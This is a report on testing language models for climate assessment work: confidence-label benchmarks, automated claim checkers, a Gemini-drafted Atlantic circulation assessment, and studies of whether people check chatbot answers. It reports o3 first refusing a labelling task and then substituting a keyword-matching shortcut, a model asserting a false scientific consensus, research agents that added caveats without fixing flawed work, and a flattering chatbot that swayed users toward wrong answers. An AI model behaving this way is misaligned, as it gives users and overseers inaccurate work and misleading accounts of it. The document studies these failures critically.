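Researchers can use the IPCC's calibrated language to test how well models handle qualifiers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences from AR6 that end with a confidence level. They hid the level in 300 of these sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high.

In June 2023, GPT-4 correctly identified the confidence level the IPCC had assigned to climate statements at most 47% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and three people without climate training scored 36%. The models overstated confidence in statements the IPCC had rated low or medium, where exaggeration does the most harm. They were also about twice as good at distinguishing confidence levels in the first of the three AR6 reports, which came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended. Their answers may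 therefore reflect memorized text rather than an assessment of the evidence.

Two years later, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 48.7%. More time to reason didn't help much. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved from 41.7% to 45% with a little reasoning, but with more it fell to about 36% and became more overconfident.

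OpenAI's o3 at first refused to label all 300 sentences. When the researchers insisted, it wrote a short program that looked for certain words, such as "very likely" for high confidence and "suggest" for medium. The program got 40.7% right, which was better than the three people did, though it had no information about the evidence. It also treats likelihood as confidence, while the IPCC keeps the two scales separate, since scientists can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

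When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its score rose to 89.3%. They conclude that models mostly lack access to the right evidence, not the ability to reason about it. A simpler explanation is that the search found the original AR6 sentence, with the confidence level at the end. AR6 is freely available online, and the researchers describe no step to keep it out of the results. The score probably measures how well the model can look up a rating, and it is little evidence of whether the model could rate a new finding.

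This result is still useful for someone checking a draft, because the fifth step is to look up the rating. A model with search can find the source sentence for each IPCC claim and put the two side by side. About one label in ten is wrong, so a person has to look at the pairs, but that takes seconds.

Choosing a hidden confidence label is also a different task from keeping a visible one while writing. Muccione and colleagues printed three answers from their first trial to a question about phasing out fossil fuels, two of them based on AR6. None contains an IPCC confidence level. The answer GPT-4 wrote without the reports uses "likely" in its everyday sense, but a reader who knows the IPCC's vocabulary could mistake it for one of the panel's probability terms.

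A checker can search the draft for every "likely", "confidence" and "virtually certain" and trace each to a sentence in the source. If the source has no such sentence, the authors have to remove the term or make the judgement themselves. The checker should also look for findings that have a confidence level in the source but not in the draft, which a word search of the draft won't reveal.

### Automated claim checkers

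Software that compares claims with evidence could do part of this work. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024) describes Climinator, a system based on GPT-4. It splits a statement into smaller claims and passes them to several "advocates", language models that each answer from one collection: AR6, reports of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), or one of two large sets of scientific abstracts. One version adds GPT-4 without documents as another advocate. Another model, the "mediator", combines the advocates' verdicts. If the verdicts differ, it can send the advocates questions and prompt them to reassess the claim until there is a single verdict.

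The team tested Climinator on 170 claims that scientists had already judged for the website Climate Feedback. When the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", it agreed with the scientists on 97% of them. With seven options, such as "misleading" or "lacks context", agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for GPT-4 alone.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the scientists had rejected 156 of the 170 claims, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 92%. The scientists had rejected three of the 15 claims that Climinator accepted, and Climinator rejected two of the 14 that the scientists had accepted. One of those two was that sea level could rise by six or seven feet by 2100, which is close to the rise that the IPCC could not rule out.

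These numbers are small, but they matter for anyone who wants to use such a tool to check a model's draft. Most claims in a draft are roughly true, and the faults are usually a missing condition or too much certainty, so the seven-option test is closer to the task of checking one. *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, a blog post by the system's developers, suggests that legislators could rely on a tool like this before they pass a policy. On these results, such a tool would be better at rejecting well-known myths than at approving a briefing.

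A second test, on 163 claims from Skeptical Science, gave 99% agreement. But that website doesn't use fixed verdicts, so the team derived them from the site's explanations using GPT-4, which was also used to produce the answers being tested.

Leippold and colleagues acknowledge that Climinator may miss recent findings and evidence behind paywalls. Its two sets of abstracts covered 2015 to 2022. Abstracts are free to read, but they often leave out the sample size, conditions and exceptions given in the full text. In the Port Ellery example, a checker with only Lindqvist's abstract could easily have accepted the claim about flood damage.

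When a model lacks evidence, the safe response is to report that. The advocate with the WMO reports did so for a quarter of the Climate Feedback claims, but the complete system gave a verdict on every one. Giving a verdict is reasonable if another advocate has good evidence, but the user should still see which collections supported it, because a verdict of "correct" can be based on one relevant abstract or on four bodies of evidence that agree.

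Conflicting evidence is a harder problem. The advocates didn't always agree on the Climate Feedback claims. For example, the IPCC advocate rated the claim that the Amazon is near a tipping point as mostly accurate, while the WMO advocate found too little information to judge it. But the mediator settled every claim after the first round, so the debate that is central to the design never took place. To provoke one, the team added an advocate that drew on reports by climate change deniers. When this advocate debated only the IPCC advocate, accuracy was 58% after the first round and 95% after the second. This is good evidence that the system can resist bad arguments, but it doesn't show what happens when both sides have sound studies, as with the Atlantic circulation. In such cases, a system that continues until it reaches one verdict may report a consensus that scientists haven't reached.

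Newer work hasn't solved this. In ClimateCheck, each system compared a claim with one abstract at a time, so the competition didn't test how systems handle conflicting studies. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* includes a dataset with "conflicting evidence" as a possible verdict, and the models chose "refutes" too often. The checker in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has instructions to cite both sides when a conflict in the evidence is unresolved. A good citation for each side is more useful than any verdict to a person doing the sixth step.

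ClimateCheck measured how often systems mistake weak evidence for support. The best entry scored 0.74 out of 1 for its verdicts, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The three systems that Abu Ahmad and colleagues analysed labelled abstracts as supporting a claim in 27%, 29% and 48% of cases where the abstract didn't contain enough information to settle it. The system with the highest rate also labelled 39% of the abstracts that refuted a claim as supporting it.

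If the same rates held for an agency's report with 20 unsupported claims, between five and ten would pass as supported. The rates may be lower for text in scientific language. They may also be lower for stronger models, since the best of the three entries used an open model with 120 billion parameters and the worst used GPT-4o-mini. Better instructions might also help. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions and words such as "approximately", much like the fourth and fifth steps. Given what Peters and Chin-Yee found about asking for accuracy, a team should measure whether such instructions work.

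An agency can test a checker on its own texts by planting 20 false or exaggerated claims among 80 good ones and counting how many of the 20 the checker passes. If it catches most of them, people can start with the claims it flags, which will usually contain more errors than the rest. They should still read the sources behind a random sample of the claims it approved, and behind every claim that could change a decision.

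Some claims are unsuitable for this kind of checker, however much it improves. The systems in ClimateCheck had the most trouble refuting claims that climate solutions won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Claims about solutions often depend on costs and values, which a scientific abstract can't settle. Refuting claims that the science is unreliable means citing science to someone who has rejected it as a source. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest passing both kinds of claim to a person.

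## Writing an assessment with a model: the Atlantic circulation study

A report can misjudge the evidence even if every reference exists and every number matches its source. In November and December 2025, staff at Google DeepMind and 13 climate scientists tested how well expert oversight deals with this problem. A language model drafted an assessment of the Atlantic overturning circulation, and the scientists then reworked it. Buck and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

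### Why the question has no quick answer

The circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. Meltwater from Greenland and extra rain make the surface water fresher and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. The current also brings the salt that helps the water sink. If the current weakens, less salt arrives, which could weaken it further until it collapses. Northern Europe would then cool sharply, and the tropical rain belt would shift south, away from farms in West Africa and India that depend on the monsoon.

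Moored instruments have measured the circulation across the Atlantic since 2004. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), the part of AR6 for general readers, explains that this record is too short to separate a long-term trend from natural swings. For earlier decades, scientists depend on indirect evidence such as sea-surface temperatures. Most climate models show the circulation weakening this century without collapsing, but some researchers think the models make it too stable.

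### The tool and the three phases

The scientists worked in the Assistant, a text editor built around Gemini. They could select a passage and write an instruction to the model or a message to a colleague. The model responded to instructions with revised text, which the scientists could accept, change or reject. A side panel held the sources, and the scientists had to add a paper there before the report could cite it. They could also search the web and a collection of about 1,660 papers on the circulation, and ask the model questions in a shared chat.

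| Phase | What happened | Scientists | Versions | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | The model proposed an outline and the scientists revised it | 8 | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Sections | The model expanded the outline into a draft, and small groups each reworked a section | 13 | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | The model joined the sections and the scientists edited the whole | 4 | 10 | 7 h 28 min |
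| Total | | 13 | 104 | 46 h 33 min |

To find sources for the draft, the model went through the whole collection in batches and kept the papers it rated most relevant to each section. The draft had 26 references. The scientists raised the number to 79, then cut it to 67 in the final report, which is almost 8,000 words long.

The 13 scientists had plenty of experience leading IPCC and similar reports, though only a minority had published on this circulation. They spent an average of about three and a half hours each, but the time was divided very unevenly between sections. Four people put nearly 15 hours into the evidence for a slowdown, while one person finished the introduction in half an hour and three dealt with the conclusions in 45 minutes. Most sentences therefore had far fewer than 13 reviewers.

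### Retention and intervention

Buck and colleagues measured how much of the draft survived by matching its sentences with those of the final report. Two sentences match if the final one expresses a theme or concept that is also in the draft one. **Retention** is the share of draft sentences that have a match in the final report:

123 / 131 = 93.9%

**Intervention** is the share of sentences in the final report that have no match in the draft:

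1 − 120 / 288 = 58.3%

For the outline, retention was 98.8% and intervention 37.2%. Gemini did the matching, but the counts are probably sound, because one of the researchers inspected every pair and found no mistakes, and a simpler method gave broadly similar results.

A draft sentence counts as retained if it merely shares a theme with a sentence in the final text, so a draft sentence predicting a collapse by 2050 would match a final sentence ruling one out. The high retention is therefore weaker evidence of the draft's quality than Buck and colleagues take it to be. The two draft sentences that the paper describes as needing the most consequential corrections were both misleading, yet they appear in its list of matched pairs and so count as retained.

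Intervention is also easy to misread because it depends heavily on length. The final report has 157 more sentences than the draft, so intervention would have been 54.5% even if every draft sentence had survived and matched exactly one final sentence. The paper credits the scientists with 58.3% of the final content, but a sentence without a match is not necessarily a person's work. The scientists often told the model what to add and let it write the text, and 78 of the 104 versions they submitted were AI-generated revisions. About a quarter of the content of these revisions came from the model itself, according to an estimate by Gemini that nobody validated.

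Retention is the same whether an editor polishes a sentence, adds a caveat or reverses the claim. A team that wants to know whether a draft was right should therefore sort the matched pairs by whether and how their meaning changed. Two people could sort 123 sentences in a day and report how many claims changed.

### What the scientists corrected

In the draft's conclusions, the model wrote that the scientific community "has achieved consensus" that the circulation is weakening and that human influence is a significant cause. It cited only a 2024 review article by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf. The scientists replaced the claim with a statement that several lines of evidence suggest the circulation "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century.

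The other major correction concerned the stated level of confidence. The draft gave medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times, while the final report gives low confidence in attributing a long-term decline solely to human influence. Buck and colleagues describe this as lowering the confidence level from medium to low, but the claim itself also changed. A scientist could be fairly sure that the circulation has weakened and still doubt that people are the only cause.

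The scientists made both changes because the draft had missed some evidence. The draft's claim of a long-term decline relied mainly on sea-surface temperatures, which suggest that the circulation is at its weakest in a thousand years. The scientists added a study of ocean measurements going back to the 1930s, which finds no significant decline, and a reconstruction based on heat exchange between sea and air, which finds none between 1963 and 2017.

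The model's draft has a section on whether a collapse is near, with arguments on both sides, but it leaves out the less famous dispute over whether the circulation has weakened at all. Buck and colleagues write that the model seemed to smooth over conflicts to present a unified narrative. A reader who saw the first debate set out fairly would have had little reason to suspect that the second was missing.

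The draft cites Rahmstorf's article 17 times, far more than any other source, which was a warning sign. It even cites the article, together with a study that predicts a collapse this century, as a source for the IPCC's conclusions. Counting how often a draft cites each source takes a few minutes and can show that an apparent survey of the field relies heavily on one person's reading of it. The final report, which is over twice as long as the draft and has many more sources, still cites the article more than 20 times.

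These errors came partly from the outline, which eight scientists had approved. It already contained the words "consensus on ongoing AMOC weakening" (AMOC is the usual abbreviation for the circulation) and gave medium confidence that the circulation had weakened. A note at the end labelled the confidence levels as placeholders. One participant complained to colleagues about asserting key findings so early, because they should come last. When the model expanded the outline, it presented the placeholder as a finding. Leaving the confidence levels blank until the authors had read the evidence would have avoided this.

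### An error that survived

In its first outline, the model wrote that AR6 rates an abrupt collapse before 2100 as "very unlikely", which in IPCC usage means a chance of at most 10%. According to Stellenbosch University's School for Climate Studies, AR6 gives only medium confidence that the circulation's decline will not involve an abrupt collapse before 2100. Earlier IPCC reports had used "very unlikely", which AR6 replaced with this more guarded statement.

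The scientists corrected the citation from Rahmstorf to AR6 but kept the wording, which appears twice in the final report, including once in the conclusions. It remained through 104 versions, and people who had led IPCC reports did not remove it, perhaps because it sounded familiar. Nobody can quickly check whether the circulation will collapse, but anyone can look up what AR6 concluded about it in a minute.

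Other faults remained in the final report. The scientists removed the word "catastrophic" from one sentence about a collapse, which Buck and colleagues list among the improvements, but the report's closing remarks refer to "catastrophic global impacts". The report ends by calling rapid emissions cuts "the only robust strategy", almost exactly as the draft did, although one participant had repeatedly asked colleagues not to be prescriptive. The Assistant ran an automatic reference check as the last step, but the text never cites two of the 67 listed references, one of them the 1961 paper that introduced the idea of two stable states.

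These are small faults in a report that otherwise improved a great deal, and a team writing by hand would have made mistakes too. But they show that the number of errors the scientists corrected is a poor guide to how many remained. Nobody outside the team graded the final report, so there is no count of the remaining errors.

Another team handled references more cautiously. People and language models drafted the report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) together in late 2025. Before publication, each co-author independently checked every reference, both by hand and with language models.

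 Before publication, each of its co-authors independently reviewed every reference, using both language models and checks by hand.

### What the participants thought

All 13 scientists answered a survey afterwards. None completely trusted the model to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence. Four mostly trusted it, five trusted it somewhat but thought its work needed heavy checking, and four did not trust it at all. Eight had seen it being too agreeable, though only one saw this often. For example, when a participant pressed the model to consider a study with conflicting results, it could give that study too much space compared with the many others. One scientist had added provocative papers to see how the model and the co-authors would respond.

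Their distrust probably made the oversight better than it would be in ordinary use. They knew they were taking part in a test, and some were looking for weaknesses. An author with a deadline and a draft that reads well may be less suspicious.

The survey also covered anchoring, the tendency of a first proposal to limit what people go on to consider. Four of the 13 (31%) agreed that the draft had anchored their thinking and narrowed the evidence or perspectives they considered, three disagreed and six were neutral. Buck and colleagues report "no majority concern". But people are bad at judging their own anchoring, because they can't easily tell what they would have thought of without the draft.

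The documents give mixed evidence. The final report's seven main sections follow the order that the model proposed before any scientist edited the text. Experts might well have chosen the same order, since it resembles that of many climate assessments. The scientists also changed some of the framing. They shortened the heading "Evidence for AMOC Variability and Recent Slowdown" to "Evidence for AMOC Variability", removing a phrase that treated a disputed slowdown as fact. After one participant called the treatment of risks "ad hoc and bizarre", they rebuilt that section around four key risks.

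Only a comparison could show whether starting from a model's draft makes experts more likely to miss evidence. One group would start from the draft and another from a blank page, and outside specialists would look for evidence that either group had missed. The Atlantic study had no control group, whereas CLINB at least compared its hybrid answers with answers that models wrote alone.

### How much time the model saved

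Nine participants estimated how long the work would have taken without the model. Most answers were between 100 and 200 hours, roughly two to four times the 46.5 hours logged. In response to a separate question, four of the 13 scientists put the speed-up at more than ten times. If that applied to the whole report, the work would have taken over 465 hours without the model.

The answers differ partly because the survey asked how long each person's own contribution would have taken without the model, but most people seem to have estimated the time for the whole report. One scientist who had logged two hours estimated that the same contribution would have taken 16 hours without the model. All the estimates are from memory, and the participants are also co-authors of the paper, along with the Google DeepMind staff whose tool they were judging.

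The log is also approximate, because it includes some idle time and leaves out reading and proofreading outside the tool. The team also collected the 1,660 papers in advance, which another group would have to do for its own topic. Some saving is plausible, since every participant reported one, but its size is uncertain. No participant considered the report ready for peer review. Eight thought it needed minor polish and two a significant overhaul, and these revisions would use up some of the time saved.

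The study also switched models after the outline, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Nine of the 13 scientists noticed no clear difference or couldn't separate it from other improvements to the tool. The outline took only 11% of the time, so the change probably had little effect on the total time. Both models are now old, and a newer one might write a better first draft, or one whose errors are more persuasive.

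### Should a model write the first draft?

The IPCC's ban on AI drafting in the Cities report would have ruled out this way of working. Supporters of the ban can point to the phrase "very unlikely", which passed from the model's first outline into the conclusions even though the reviewers were unusually well qualified. They can also argue that authors work out what they think by writing. Eight of the 13 scientists found editing the model's drafts less tiring than writing from scratch. That is welcome if they were spared only dull work, but less so if they also did less of the thinking.

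Arguably, the oversight mostly worked. The scientists found the false consensus, added the missing studies and wrote a much more careful report in about a working week of combined time. Buck and colleagues suggest that experts may scrutinise a text more closely when they don't have to draft it. The tool also kept a history of every passage, so a reviewer could trace where a sentence came from, which is seldom possible when people email drafts to each other. Authors without such a tool may also miss important studies.

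The study doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them. It is good evidence that experts can turn a flawed draft into a better report, but it didn't test whether they would have written a better one without the draft. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems reasonable not to use models for the conclusions and confidence ratings, where an early suggestion can do the most harm. There is less reason to bar models from background passages, such as an explanation of how the circulation works. A team that does use a model's draft could have each expert write down the main findings and their confidence in them before reading it. The team would then need to explain any difference between those notes and the final report.

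### Other tests of open-ended work

No study appears to have repeated the experiment on another climate topic with a control group. The closest later case is *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that buildings, vehicles and people release in cities. Its team used AI to apply selection criteria to a large literature and sent papers to human reviewers when a decision needed scientific judgement. The reviewers recorded their reasons, which the team used to refine the criteria. The team was pleased with the result but warned that it came from one group and one topic, which is also the main weakness of the Atlantic study.

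Outside climate science, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They base this partly on an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. It did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. If this gap exists, an assessment team can learn little about how well a model does open-ended work from better scores on easily verifiable tasks.

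As in the Atlantic draft, the papers' conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and the papers engaged only shallowly with the literature. AI reviewers had pointed out many of these problems during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the papers.

The experiment covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. The experiment also tested models that companies have since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer ones, which is the only way to find out whether the gap is growing. The agents also worked alone, whereas the scientists in the Atlantic study could stop the model whenever it went wrong.

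Models do better at some open-ended tasks than at others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from those of the top-rated human reviewer, and about a quarter of the points AI reviewers raised were unlike any that human reviewers made. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two people, so a panel of models would add less variety than its size suggests.

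An assessment team could therefore reverse the roles in the Atlantic study. The scientists would write the first draft, and a model would look for missing studies, unsupported claims and confidence levels that don't match their sources. The model's suggestions could still mislead the scientists, but by then they would have formed their own view. This would save less time than having the model write the draft, and nobody has tested whether the resulting report would be better.

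## Whether people check what a model tells them

Unlike the scientists in the Atlantic study, most people who ask a language model a question are not testing it. Researchers have used surveys, logs of the pages people open, and experiments in which some answers are wrong to study whether these people check what the model tells them. People report far more checking in surveys than the logs record, and in the experiments checking did not always help.

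### What people say they do

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in six countries. A third of respondents said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Half of those who had seen such answers trusted them.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK study by Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview (Google's summary on its results page) and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The question was about media links, so someone who would open a government page or a journal article might still have said no.

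Almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finished their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of those who used it once a month. Reeves attributes the difference to habit, but people who are easily satisfied with AI answers may use them more.

About a third of users saw no need to click on a citation when they completely distrusted the source, and about as many saw no need when they completely trusted it. Readers who trust the IPCC may be less likely to click on a citation to it in an answer about climate, even though the model may have misreported what the IPCC wrote.

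*Where Information Comes From*, by the research centre CNTI, draws on interviews with people in the US and India who use chatbots every week. The centre also watched them using chatbots. Most took links in an answer as proof that it was accurate. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

The people CNTI interviewed made an effort to check answers mainly when a mistake would be serious or when an answer contradicted what they believed. Checking when the stakes are high makes sense, but people who check only surprising answers will miss any error that fits their beliefs. For example, someone who expects the sea to rise quickly is unlikely to question a figure that is too high. When interviewees did check, they most often compared the answer with a second chatbot's. CNTI gives no counts because it chose interviewees for variety, not to represent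 the population.

### What browsing logs record

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses March 2025 browsing data from 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a link in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

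A missing click doesn't prove blind trust in the summary. Pew looked only at the next page each person opened, so someone who doubted the summary and searched again in different words counted as continuing to search, though a new search may be a better check than opening a link. Other people already knew the answer, or found the summary useless and gave up. Pew also matched clicks against only the first three links in each summary, and collected the summaries in April, when Google may have been citing different pages.

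But these gaps probably don't explain the difference from the surveys. If a third of people clicked through even half the time, and searched about as often as everyone else, they alone would have clicked through in about 17% of all visits. The surveys covered other countries and later versions of the tools, but people most likely overestimate how often they click.

The comparison between 8% and 15% has a different weakness because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 60% of searches that began with a question word. People who search for a website by name usually want to click on it whether or not a summary appears.

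In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing. On searches for which Google had a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search and those who had it hidden clicked 0.61, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. On other searches, the two groups behaved alike.

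In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. People were just as satisfied with their searches without summaries.

Most of the clicks lost to AI summaries were probably not checks, since people usually open a search result to find an answer. But a person who opens the page also sees its date, its author and the paragraphs around the answer, which can help them judge it even if they didn't set out to check it. People who read only the summary miss this context, and few of them go on to check the answer deliberately.

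### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

Logs don't record whether an answer was right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled this in *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment in which 199 people were given six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer, including links, from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button next to the answer opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded every page participants visited.

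Eighty-two participants (41%) opened at least one non-AI website for every question, 54 did so for only some questions, and 63 (32%) never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answers. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more. People with high trust opened fewer outside pages and instead asked the same chatbot more questions.

The 41% is probably higher than it would be in daily life. Participants had a search button, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The team also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. That is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the people who rely on chatbots most.

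Half the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts but added emojis and began with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of choosing its answer were about twice those of people who got the neutral version, although both groups checked equally often. Warmth did not clearly reduce the number of right answers, apparently because many people who rejected the chatbot's mistake chose another wrong option. The team tested for many effects, so this result needs to be replicated. Still, an agency has little to lose by telling its chatbot not to flatter people.

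Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, while those who searched the web were not. This difference between people does not show that a second chatbot is the better check, because the same person did no better on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual. Consulting another AI helped mainly by persuading people to accept the chatbot's correct answers, and had no clear benefit when the chatbot was wrong.

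The questions also put web search at a disadvantage, because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's mistake. For the question on forests, the wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. Someone who found French Guiana at the top of a list would have thought the chatbot was right. A search can also seem to confirm a wrong answer to a climate question, since a widely repeated error appears on many websites.

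Links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. Even the participants who checked most almost always ran a new search instead of reading the cited source. A new search can show that a claim is true, but it doesn't show whether the cited source supports the claim, which an officer preparing a public report also needs to know.

### Links that reassure

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people asked their own questions on a website that ran on ChatGPT and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of the 197 who saw citations, 87 saw random ones taken from other people's questions.

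People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but more people checked the citations when there were five. Checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, not opening the page. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%.

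People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked in this way. When the links were random, checked answers averaged 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. It is unclear from the experiment whether seeing an irrelevant web address removed the trust that citations had added, or whether the people who checked already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result.

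Even the relevant citations were not the source of the answers, because the software found them by searching Google for the finished answer and attaching the top results. A reader who hovered over a citation and saw a respectable address would have learned nothing about where the answer came from. Some commercial chatbots do write from the pages they cite, but a reader can't tell from the address alone whether the page was used to write the answer or added afterwards.

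### Following wrong advice

People can check some answers by thinking about them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, that used puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a mug and a spoon cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon. Many people answer that the spoon costs £1, but it costs 50p. Participants could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

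The first study took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those who had the assistant used it for just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

| Situation | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
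| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the assistant misled. More than half the answers were wrong even without it, and some people who followed it would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never asked the assistant. If accuracy on those puzzles was unaffected, it fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did ask.

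People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In climate work, people could therefore rate fewer findings as low confidence than the evidence warrants.

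In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0% in the group without these incentives, but still followed more than half of it. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious.

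Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback only together, so it isn't clear which helped. An employer could offer a bonus, but immediate feedback requires someone who already knows the answer.

### Whether experts check more

Specialists have more knowledge to compare an answer with and more to lose from a mistake, so they might check more often, or notice errors without looking anything up. The experiments above can't confirm this. Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles rather than doing their jobs, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people.

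Reasoning ability and knowledge of AI seem to help when a model is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. But people who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Familiarity is not expertise, but specialists also read outside their own field. An oceanographer who knows a little about crop insurance, for example, may think that a paragraph on it needs no checking.

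Two studies of other professions address related questions, though neither measured how often professionals check AI output. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites a survey in which knowledge workers reported that generative AI reduced their cognitive effort. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it.

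The closest evidence from climate science comes from CLINB and the Atlantic study, in which people were asked to improve a model's text. CLINB's experts searched less than its advocates, perhaps because the experts relied on memory. The scientists in the Atlantic study missed the outdated IPCC wording although none of them completely trusted the model, so general distrust doesn't guarantee that someone will look up a particular claim.

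There is no measure of how often climate scientists, forecasters, environmental analysts and policy staff check a model's output in their ordinary work, and the studies of the public don't report separate results for climate questions. It would therefore be wrong to assume that staff at an environmental agency open 1% of links or follow 80% of wrong advice.

Checking habits may also differ within the field. Weather forecasters quickly find out whether they were right to overrule a model, and may learn from this feedback as Shaw and Nave's participants did. People who write about sea level in 2100 get no such feedback.

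An agency could measure how often its own staff check a chatbot's answers by logging which sources they open, and by planting errors in a few answers to see whether staff correct them. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, though not when, and must catch every planted error before anyone acts on it. A small test gives only a rough result. If staff correct 12 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. Even 47% would be a good reason not to rely on staff noticing mistakes by themselves.

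### Changes that get people to look at sources

Hiding Google's summaries had the largest effect on clicks in a natural setting. People opened about 60% more ordinary results per search and didn't find it harder to get information. The experiment didn't test whether their answers were more accurate. An agency could try something similar in its own tool by showing the retrieved passages first and the model's answer only on request.

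Where the sources appear on the screen also matters. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people use an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Participants had to send the assistant at least four messages and cite at least four sources. Each person used one of four layouts.

| Where the source details appeared | Times people opened a source to read | Total reading time | Times people moved the mouse over a source card |
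|---|---|---|---|
| In a list behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5 |
| In a pop-up over the citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 6 |
| In a list below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 26 |
| In a sidebar next to the answer | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 33 |

The figures are averages per person. People read the most when the list was behind a button. This layout took about 47 seconds more than the pop-up, in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes. It was also the only layout in which people opened sources significantly more often than in all the others.

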